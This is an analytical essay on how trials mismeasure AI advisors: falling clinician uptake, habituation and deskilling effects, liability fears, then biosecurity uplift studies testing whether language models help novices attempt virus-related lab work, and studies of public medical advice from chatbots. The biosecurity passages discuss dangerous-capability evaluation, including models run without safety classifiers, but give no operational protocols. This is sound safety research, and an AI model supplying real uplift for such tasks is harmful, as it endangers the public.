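A discretionary trial is realistic only if people keep using the advisor afterwards about as often as they did in the trial, and in the same kinds of case. This did not hold for an American tool meant to reduce unnecessary antibiotics. When a patient has a cough or sore throat, the tool asks the clinician a few questions, calculates the risk of strep throat or pneumonia, and offers a matching set of orders. In its first trial, clinicians completed the calculation 68% of the time. Mann, Hess and colleagues (2019) adapted the tool for 33 clinics in two other health systems, as they describe in *Adaptive design of a clinical decision support tool*. After six months, clinicians completed the calculation 17% of the time in one system and 5% in the other. The researchers provided more training and refined the tool, but at 12 months the figures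 were 14% and 4%.

If the benefit were proportional to use, a clinic with 17% uptake would get a quarter of the benefit seen in the first trial, and one with 5% would get about a fourteenth.

This fall is unlikely to be due to people working differently when they know researchers are watching, because the second rollout was also a trial and the researchers monitored use throughout. Some of the fall may come from changes to the tool rather than from the new clinics. In the second rollout, the tool appeared for broader complaints, such as any cough, and clinicians could ignore its first alert without clicking.

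When Mann and colleagues interviewed more than 75 staff, some said the tool appeared too often or too early in the visit, or was one more thing to do. Clinicians who had missed the original training never tried it. Others had stopped because they had learned the rule and no longer needed the calculator. Their low use may be a sign of success, since they can prescribe just as well without the tool. Researchers who count only how often people open an advisor will confuse these clinicians with those who never tried it.

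Uptake also depends on who receives the advice. According to *Barriers and Enablers for Sustaining Nurse-Led Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools*, low adoption limited the impact of decision support tools, and a later trial gave them to nurses, who had adopted decision support more readily than physicians had. Coaching can also raise uptake, as it did in Kenya, and a directive format may too. A hospital that leaves out a trial's coaching or changes its format therefore shouldn't expect the same uptake.

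### An emergency department where use kept falling

Uptake can fall sharply within a single trial. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, an advisor that combines several language models. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the advisor. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

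Doctors also used the software less as their shifts went on. Each additional hour reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). For example, if the odds fell at a constant rate, a doctor who opened it for 70% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 39% after four hours and 14% after eight.

Yesil plausibly blames fatigue, but hours worked may also reflect a growing queue or a different mix of patients. A simpler display might help if doctors are tired, but they might need more colleagues if the queue is too long. The odds of doctors opening the tool were also about three times as high for radiology consultations, so a hospital with more of those might see higher uptake.

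If use fell steadily, it averaged about 49% over the four weeks. That average would be a poor forecast for the fifth week, because use was down to 30% by then and might still have been falling. The forecast would have been worse if the trial had recruited patients only during the first hours of each shift.

### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate people's first reaction to the advisor from what happens as they get used to it. Each compares average outcomes at the same time, *t*, for people with different histories of using the advisor. The table gives made-up results for doctors who each decide 1,000 similar cases at time *t*.

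| History | Symbol | Right decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Has never had the advisor | *Y*(never) | 710 |
| Has it for the first time at *t* | *Y*(new) | 796 |
| Has had it for every case, including those at *t* | *Y*(always) | 710 |
| Had it for every case until *t*, then lost it | *Y*(lost) | 670 |

The *immediate effect* is what the advisor does for someone who has never used it:

δ = *Y*(new) − *Y*(never) = 79.6% − 71.0% = +8.6 points.

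The *habituation effect* is the difference that earlier use makes to someone who has the advisor now:

Δ = *Y*(always) − *Y*(new) = 71.0% − 79.6% = −8.6 points.

The *global effect* compares having the advisor all along with never having it:

τ = *Y*(always) − *Y*(never) = 71.0% − 71.0% = 0 points.

The global effect is always the sum of the other two, τ = δ + Δ, because *Y*(new) cancels out. Here the gain from first use and the loss from habituation are equal, so a trial that measured only the global effect would show no change. A hospital might then discard the advisor as useless, even though it had worked well until people got used to it. A very short trial would instead lead the hospital to expect a gain of 8.6 points that wouldn't last.

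When an advisor helps at first and then stops helping, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular retraining, or showing advice only in cases where people are most likely to benefit. If people instead do worse until they have learned to use the tool, the remedy is practice before deployment. A benefit can fade because people accept all the advice or because they ignore all of it. The direction of the change doesn't show which, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews. Recording the advice would also help, since people who have stopped checking it will accept more bad advice and people who have stopped reading it will accept less good advice.

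The *skilling effect* measures what the advisor does to people's unaided judgement:

λ = *Y*(lost) − *Y*(never) = 67.0% − 71.0% = −4.0 points.

The value is negative if people have become worse at deciding alone and positive if the advisor has taught them something. A loss of skill can make an advisor look better than it is. If a hospital switched off the advisor for a day to see whether it was still needed, accuracy would fall from 71% to 67%. The advisor would seem to add four percentage points, although the doctors would have been 71% accurate if they had never had it.

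### Staggered starts and stops

To estimate all four effects, researchers need people with all four histories at the same time. Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered design, which they call a stepped double wedge, to provide this. A three-month version would randomly assign people to six groups.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Advisor | Advisor | Advisor |
| Never | – | – | – |
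| Starts in month 2 | – | Advisor | Advisor |
| Starts in month 3 | – | – | Advisor |
| Stops in month 2 | Advisor | – | – |
| Stops in month 3 | Advisor | Advisor | – |

Each effect is a difference between two groups' results in month 3. The immediate effect is the result of the group that has just started using the advisor minus that of the "never" group, which has not had it. The habituation effect is the "always" group's result minus that of the group that has just started. The skilling effect is the result of the group that has just stopped minus that of the "never" group.

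The late starters matter because other things change over time besides how long doctors have used the advisor. Suppose an advisor helps less in January than it did in October. Doctors may have grown tired of it, or winter patients may be harder to help. If doctors who first use the advisor in January gain as much as the October starters did at first, harder winter patients don't explain the drop.

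The design needs a lot of people because only some of them contribute to each comparison. Wang and Baiocchi say that when a trial has few decision-makers, it may be better to give each person the advisor either always or never, which gives a more precise estimate of the global effect but doesn't separate its parts. Both designs also rely on colleagues not influencing one another. If doctors on the same ward share opinions of the software, researchers may have to randomise whole wards or hospitals, which takes even more people.

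### Why randomising case by case can mislead

Another common design shows each person the advice in a random selection of cases. It needs fewer people, and the cases with and without advice are alike. But the same people decide both, so they are already using the advisor when they decide the cases without advice, and they have used it less than they would in practice when they decide the rest.

In the example above, suppose doctors see the advice in half of their cases and half the exposure produces half the change. With advice, they get 753 of 1,000 right, halfway between the new user's 796 and the habituated user's 710. Without it, they get 690, halfway between 710 and 670. The trial would show a benefit of 6.3 points from an advisor whose long-run global effect is zero. About two-thirds of the error is because the doctors are only half habituated, and the rest is because their unaided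 judgement has declined.

The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi model people who become more likely to agree with an advisor as they use it, whether or not it is right. In a long trial, the estimated benefit would differ from the true global effect by

−(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)*β*,

where *p* is the share of cases with advice, *μ* is the share of advice that is right, and *β* is how much constant use raises the chance of agreement. With *p* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.85 and *β* = 0.2, this is −0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.07, so the trial would understate the benefit by seven points. Growing reliance helps in this model because the advice is usually right.

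The same design overstates the benefit in their model of alert fatigue, where people lose trust each time they see the advisor make a mistake. The formula gains a factor of (1 − *μ*), and *β* becomes negative. With *β* = −0.2, the error is about one point. Researchers therefore can't correct the estimate without knowing which habit people are forming.

The Dane County trial of the PSA, the risk score for arrested people, randomised whether the judge saw the score in each case. Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues found no evidence that seeing the score in earlier cases affected the judge's later decisions, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

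The staggered design avoids this bias but has more random error, so its estimate isn't always more accurate. In simulations of growing reliance, it needed more than about 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when *β* was 0.2, and more than about 3,700 when *β* was 0.05. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 people. For most trials of that size, the better reason to stagger starts and stops is to learn about habituation and skills, which case-by-case randomisation can't measure without strong assumptions.

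The review covered 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026, and in every trial at least some people used the algorithm more than once. Only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with exposure or persisted after people lost access. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and the median number of decisions per person was 28, which a busy clinician might make in a day. An AI research tool did the initial screening and data extraction, and one researcher checked the results, so the exact count may be slightly off. Even so, most discretionary trials measure how people use an advisor when it is new to them.

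### Fear of being sued

The law may also change how doctors use an advisor after a trial, even if the software and the patients stay the same. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on experiments with mock jurors, published in 2025. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient, and 78.7% did when the radiologist missed a flagged lung cancer.

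For comparison, Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that jurors in the brain bleed scenario sided with the patient about 56% of the time when AI wasn't mentioned, and 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too. The AI's disagreement therefore hurt the radiologist much more than its agreement helped. Jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI made mistakes.

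The radiologist was wrong in every scenario, so these results show a penalty for mistaken overrides, not for overrides in general. A doctor who correctly rejects bad advice will rarely end up in court for it. But doctors don't know in advance which of their overrides are mistaken, so the penalty could discourage correct ones too.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the treatment from the effect of the AI's advice. In the study, 1,202 American adults imagined judging a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

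| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the doctor scored 0.42 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed, which is a modest difference. Even the lowest average was above the midpoint. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The physicians also thought it less reasonable to reject a standard recommendation than to accept it. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

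Legal worries can also keep doctors from using an advisor at all. For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs, and found that uncertainty about liability would lead them to avoid using it. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports that 3 of 20 clinicians interviewed worried about the legal consequences of not following a recommendation. Legal worries could therefore lead fewer doctors to consult an advisor, and lead those who do to override it less.

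It could also change which advice they follow. Suppose an AI flags 50 scans that radiologists consider normal, and 10 of them show disease. In a trial, the radiologists order further tests for 8 of those 10 patients and for 10 of the other 40, so they follow 36% of the flags. After a well-publicised lawsuit, they follow all 50 flags. They find two more cases of disease but order 30 more unnecessary tests, and a trial that ended before the lawsuit would not have predicted either change.

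*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Hospitals may respond by changing how radiologists work. In an experiment described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who read a scan once, after the AI had flagged it, but 53% faulted one who had also read it beforehand. If a hospital has its radiologists read scans both before and after seeing the AI's result for legal protection, a trial in which radiologists saw the result first will poorly predict how its radiologists use the AI.

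### Whether a mandate avoids the problem

When a trial requires people to follow the advice, researchers set the level of compliance themselves. But the result then applies only where somebody will enforce the same rule after the trial, and enforcement can lapse just as enthusiasm can. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, suppose a hospital adopts the mandate but enforces it in only 60% of cases, chosen at random, and the person decides alone in the rest. The total will be 0.6 × 850 + 0.4 × 710 = 794 right decisions, almost the same as the 796 that the sceptical person achieves with free choice. To predict results in use, researchers therefore need to forecast enforcement if the trial mandated compliance, just as they need to forecast uptake if it left people free to choose.

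A mandate must also require people to consult the advisor, because a rule about following advice has no effect on someone who never sees it. In the emergency department, doctors opened the software less and less often.

Liability may differ under a mandate too. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst* that the American Medical Association wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular AI product. If legislators agree, doctors under a mandate may have less to fear from following bad advice, and less reason to check for it.

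That could make the safety exceptions less effective, because they depend on people noticing when the advice is wrong. If two years of routine compliance weakened people's judgement, exceptions that once helped on balance could start to do more harm than good, and a three-month trial would probably be too short to show it.

It is far from certain that judgement would decline. Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence for such deskilling as nascent, and clinicians in Kenya seem to have learned from their advisor to avoid common mistakes. But those clinicians were free to disagree with it, and people who must comply have less reason to form an opinion first. Researchers could test this by withdrawing the advisor from some people partway through a trial of mandated compliance and comparing their decisions with those of people who never had it.

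Shahar Shelly, who developed what appears to be the same SHAKED system at Rambam hospital in Israel, also worries that doctors' ability to think without help may weaken. Shahaf (2026), in *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans Err More"), reports that Shelly proposes having the software leave one step of each decision for the doctor to complete. This would keep doctors in practice, but patients would suffer from any mistakes at that step that the software would have avoided.

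## Safety studies of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology

Participants who use an AI poorly can hide its dangers in a safety test, much as people who ignore good advice can hide an advisor's benefits in a hospital trial. Developers use uplift studies to judge whether a language model could help someone misuse biology. These studies measure how much more people can do with access to AI. Researchers usually give one group AI and the internet, and the other group the internet alone. If the first group barely uses the AI, the two groups will do about equally well. The developer may then conclude that the model adds little risk, although a more determined person could do much more with it.

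An average can also hide large gains by a few people. Suppose 5% of novices complete a difficult task with the internet alone. With AI, 90% of novices still have a 5% chance, but the other 10% are good at using it and have a 30% chance. The AI group's success rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. Researchers would need about 1,470 people in each group to detect that difference, even though AI makes the skilled users six times as likely to succeed.

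### Maximal and ordinary use

One response is to train participants or recruit skilled ones, so that the study tests something close to the best use anyone could make of the model. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run uplift studies. Most thought that participants in a test of a model's maximal capability should be trained to use AI or already know such tools well. The people who worry safety researchers most are likely to be persistent, and a developer that publishes a model's weights usually can't take them back if somebody later finds a better way to use the model.

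Getting the most out of a model differs from following all its advice, because a skilled user rejects the model's mistakes. Participants who had to follow every answer would carry out the wrong ones too, so requiring compliance could also understate the danger. The participants' own skill matters as well. The scientists who carried out GPT-5's proposals for OpenAI had laboratory skills that a novice lacks.

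The case for testing ordinary use is that a model's test score doesn't measure the practical obstacles a novice faces. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that this did not show whether a novice could use it to do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions in such tests, using the right technical terms. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and do the work by hand. Heavy coaching could remove obstacles that would stop most people.

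Whether to test ordinary or maximal use depends partly on what the developer fears. Ordinary use better indicates how many more people could do something dangerous. If a single success would be catastrophic, what the most capable of them could do matters more, and maximal use is the better guide to that.

### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory test so far, at Active Site, an American research nonprofit. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use both AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests.

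Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. Scientists then assessed the results without knowing which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's.

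Almost everyone had expected more people to succeed. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a companion study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the result. They expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. The AI group fell far short of both forecasts. But success was so rare that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so AI could have doubled a very small chance of success undetected.

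Results on the separate tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059, on a one-sided test that looks only for a benefit). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. If 20% of novices can complete a task without AI, about 28% would complete it with AI, but the data are consistent with anything from 15% to 52%. The estimated benefit is modest and very uncertain, and its upper limit would worry a cautious developer.

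### How participants used the AI

All participants had four hours of general training in using language models before randomisation, so the training can't by itself explain a difference between the groups. The trial therefore tested AI use by briefly trained novices, which is somewhere between ordinary and maximal use.

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but use ranged from almost no tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) to 1.4 million over the study. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between use and success.

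That evidence is weak, because the interval includes more than a doubling of the odds and participants chose how much to use the AI. A participant whose cells kept dying may have asked for help more often, which would make heavy use look useless even if it helped. The participants' opinions are better evidence that the models disappointed them. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

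Hong and colleagues also report a per-protocol analysis, intended to estimate the effect under ideal adherence. It covers 128 of the 153 participants, who qualified mainly through attendance. They had to attend at least 35 sessions or finish all five tasks early, and to engage with their assigned tools at least once. A training event counted as engagement, so someone could qualify without ever asking the AI a question. The analysis therefore provides very little evidence about people who use AI well. Among the 128 participants, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it (one-sided p = 0.025).

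The usage records could support a more relevant estimate, the effect on people who used the models. Only four people in the internet group reported using AI tools for the study, so researchers could divide the difference between the groups by the share of the AI group who made real use of the models. If that share was 80% and access made no difference to the rest, the 13.5-point difference in growing cells would imply an effect of 13.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 17 points, among users. But this would still be the effect of using AI as these novices did, and a more skilled user could gain more.

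### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Low success rates could mean that novices lacked manual skill or that the models misled them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed conversations and laboratory notebooks from the AI group. One core task was to assemble DNA. Of the 60 participants who started it by requesting materials, 56 appeared to have chosen the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Most of the failures therefore seemed to come from a lack of manual skill.

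The notebooks were evidence against this explanation. Only 29 of the 60 people had a workable plan in their last attempt, and the models had often given wrong advice. The success rate among those 29 was therefore 41% (12 people), about twice the 21% that the earlier count implied.

If better models had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes among its 77 people, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who found a workable plan despite bad advice may have been more capable to begin with. Still, better models could change the result of this task considerably even if novices' manual skills stayed the same.

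According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better than the 2025 models did. If newer models give good answers even to poorly written questions, the gap between what ordinary users get from a model and the most anyone could get from it should shrink, and a trial with ordinary users will understate the danger less.

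Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard. The trial gives this some support. People normally learn to grow cells from a mentor, so the task was supposed to be hard, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. But far fewer managed the other core tasks, so inexperience was still an obstacle in 2025.

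### Much larger gains on digital tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger benefit when all the work was done on a computer. The researchers, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a science background alternated between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task, either with AI or with the internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

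Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so the AI group answered correctly about three and a half times as often. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

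The AI often did better still without a novice. The table gives average scores on four of the sets.

| Task set | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

A person who had copied the best model's answers on the first test would have scored nearly twice as well as the novices who used AI as they liked. That person would have needed to know which model was best, but the result still shows that a study that lets participants use AI freely can understate what a determined person could do. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and they suggest that relying on the models too little explains part of the gap.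 Some participants had worked on evaluating language models, so experience with AI does not guarantee that someone will use it well.

Novices with AI beat every model working alone on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the back-and-forth between person and model. But a few participants had also found questions from this exam posted online, which may explain some of the advantage and led the researchers to stop collecting data on the exam early.

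AI did not help on one set of long tasks, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of what AI would otherwise have contributed. Participants also accidentally missed part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

### How both results can hold

The two studies differ in the size of the benefit. AI made correct answers about three and a half times as common on digital tasks, while the pooled laboratory estimate was 1.42, with an upper limit of 2.62. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A correct answer was enough to succeed in the digital study, but laboratory participants also needed many other things, most of which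 involved steady hands and practice.

Time may matter as well. Suppose that, in one day, a novice has a 5% chance of finding a workable plan with the internet and a 17% chance with AI, which is more than three times as likely. Over 39 days, if each day is a fresh chance and people recognise a good plan when they find one, 86% of the internet group and nearly 100% of the AI group will have a plan. The AI group is then only about 1.2 times as likely to have one, and success depends on manual skill.

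People don't really start afresh every day. About half of the participants in the AI group who began assembling DNA were still using an unworkable plan in their last attempt. But the example shows why a large benefit on a short task might not produce an equally large one over eight weeks. It also suggests that AI could save time without greatly changing who eventually succeeds, as seems to have happened with growing cells.

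Neither study shows how much AI helps people with some biology training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit, but they recruited only people with very little experience.

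### What the guidelines recommend

The first version of STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, covers reports of benchmark tests and gives only provisional advice on uplift studies. It recommends that researchers disclose what training participants had in using AI, how experienced they were, which models they could use and whether safeguards were on. If researchers provide training, they can give it to both groups so that the AI group isn't the only one to learn some biology from it. Interviewees said that participants often use AI less than researchers expect, but some had seen people rely on it so much that they forgot to use the internet.

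McCaslin and colleagues also want researchers to monitor whether participants keep to their assigned conditions, and to report what they did to prevent lapses. People in the control group may have a chatbot on their phones, and if they use it, the study will underestimate how much the AI helps.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to record actual use and define compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. It recommends comparing the groups as assigned in the main analysis, with the complier average causal effect as a check. It also advises researchers to measure people's experience with AI before randomisation and to list non-adoption among the ways the intervention might fail.

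Active Site's trial did much of this before these guidelines appeared. Its main weakness by their standard is that it defined adherence by attendance. But the 80% rule would not have solved the problem, because a participant could ask one poor question about each task and still count as compliant. For a misuse assessment, researchers need some measure of how well people use the AI, such as their score on a harmless practice problem before the trial.

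The guidelines also warn against bundling AI with other changes, such as extra training. Researchers can still follow the advice to train people for a test of maximal capability if they give the control group the same training. To measure how much training matters, they could compare three groups: internet alone, AI without training, and AI with training. The difference between the two AI groups would show how much a study of untrained users understates what people can do with AI after a little training.

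*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter threshold than usual, p < 0.005, for new claims about AI's effects. This will be hard to meet in laboratory trials. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, detecting a doubling takes about 320 people in each group by the usual standards and about 540 with the stricter threshold, while Active Site's trial had 76 or 77 in each group. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them makes studies better.

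Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, take nearly the opposite view. They think such studies vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense, and should concentrate on observing how AI helps. In their pilot with ten employees of the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, three of the five people with AI completed the work on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in the AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The control group's total is unclear, because the paper describes one further success, which would make two, but gives a total of three.

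Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot can't show what novices would achieve by themselves. Close observation helps explain a result, as the reanalysis of Active Site's notebooks showed. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect might be, and ten people are too few to establish that.

### Newer trials

The models in both main studies date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Partly for this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their novices also had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions. But they had a laboratory full of equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

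Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer but much more limited trial. Reflection, an AI developer, asked a small number of novices to plan a dangerous biological project in five hours, using either a pre-release version of its Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. Nobody did laboratory work. Graders looked for 14 elements that a successful plan would need. Plans included an average of 6.6 of these with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam.

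Unlike the earlier trials, this comparison measures what Beam would add for somebody who could already use Kimi K3, and the results suggest it would add little. Without a group that had only the internet, the comparison can't show how much either model helps. The scores also don't show whether Beam lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or was asked poor questions. Many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed doubted that planning on paper was a good stand-in for a real threat. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, and Active Site intends to repeat its own trial as models and users change.

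## Safety studies of people who take an assistant's advice

An AI assistant can also harm the person it advises, for example by recommending rest to somebody who needs an ambulance. Researchers can't ethically order members of the public to follow advice like that, so they can rarely run a mandated-compliance trial. A developer can instead run a standalone evaluation and count every dangerous answer as a harm, as if everybody would follow it. This count includes bad advice that some people would ignore, but it may still underestimate the total harm because it leaves out people who ignore good advice. Ignoring a warning to go to hospital can do as much damage as following a recommendation to stay at home.

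### Why full compliance is not the worst case

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 conversations about health. In 20 of them it gives harmful advice, and 12 of those people follow it. In another 100 it correctly warns the person to seek urgent care, and 40 of them ignore the warning. Assume that each harmful recommendation followed and each correct warning ignored leads to one bad outcome. There would then be 20 bad outcomes if everyone had to follow the advice, and 12 + 40 = 52 if people chose for themselves.

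Full compliance adds the 8 bad outcomes that people avoided by rejecting harmful advice and removes the 40 they suffered by ignoring warnings. If all errors do equal harm, free choice is safer only when correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. The table lists some changes that would make free choice safer here.

| Version of the example | Harm under full compliance | Harm under free choice |
|---|---|---|
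| Original numbers | 20 | 12 + 40 = 52 |
| People ignore only 5 warnings | 20 | 12 + 5 = 17 |
| The assistant makes 120 harmful recommendations, and people follow 72 | 120 | 72 + 40 = 112 |
| Following a harmful recommendation does ten times as much damage as ignoring a warning | 200 | 120 + 40 = 160 |

If the other numbers stay the same, free choice becomes safer when people ignore fewer than eight warnings, or when a harmful recommendation does more than five times as much damage as an ignored warning. The damage could easily exceed five times as much if the assistant occasionally recommended a fatal drug dose and most people who ignored its warnings recovered anyway.

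Assuming full compliance can also make an assistant look better than no assistant when it is actually worse. Suppose that, without the assistant, 50 of the 100 people who need urgent care would stay at home and have bad outcomes, while the 20 who received harmful recommendations would have been fine. A developer who assumed full compliance would expect the assistant to reduce the number of bad outcomes from 50 to 20, but with free choice the number would rise to 52.

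### Members of the public with a language model

A trial at Oxford found the largest gap between a model's answers and its users' decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 British adults what they would do in medical scenarios, such as a student's sudden and severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

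The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model or its users named at least one relevant condition.

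| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

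The models did less well at choosing a course of action. Alone, they picked the best one 56.3% of the time on average. Fewer than 44.2% of the people using them did, about the same as in the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, the kind of mistake that caused most of the harm in the example above.

### Where the information went missing

About 26 percentage points of the fall in the table occurred as information passed from the scenario to the model. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress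 could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

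At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the person's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they had shortened the list without becoming much better at separating right conditions from wrong ones.

Better compliance could have recovered only the relevant conditions that the model mentioned but people left out of their answers. Somebody who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have named a relevant one about 69% of the time, far below the 95% that the model achieved alone. About two-thirds of the copied conditions would also have been wrong, which might well matter to a worried patient even though this scoring rule doesn't penalize it.

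The trial has some limits. Participants relayed symptoms from a written description, whereas people who are ill may describe their symptoms more fully, or less clearly because they are frightened. Participants also received only £2.25 each, so they had little reason to keep asking questions. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, using models that developers have since replaced.

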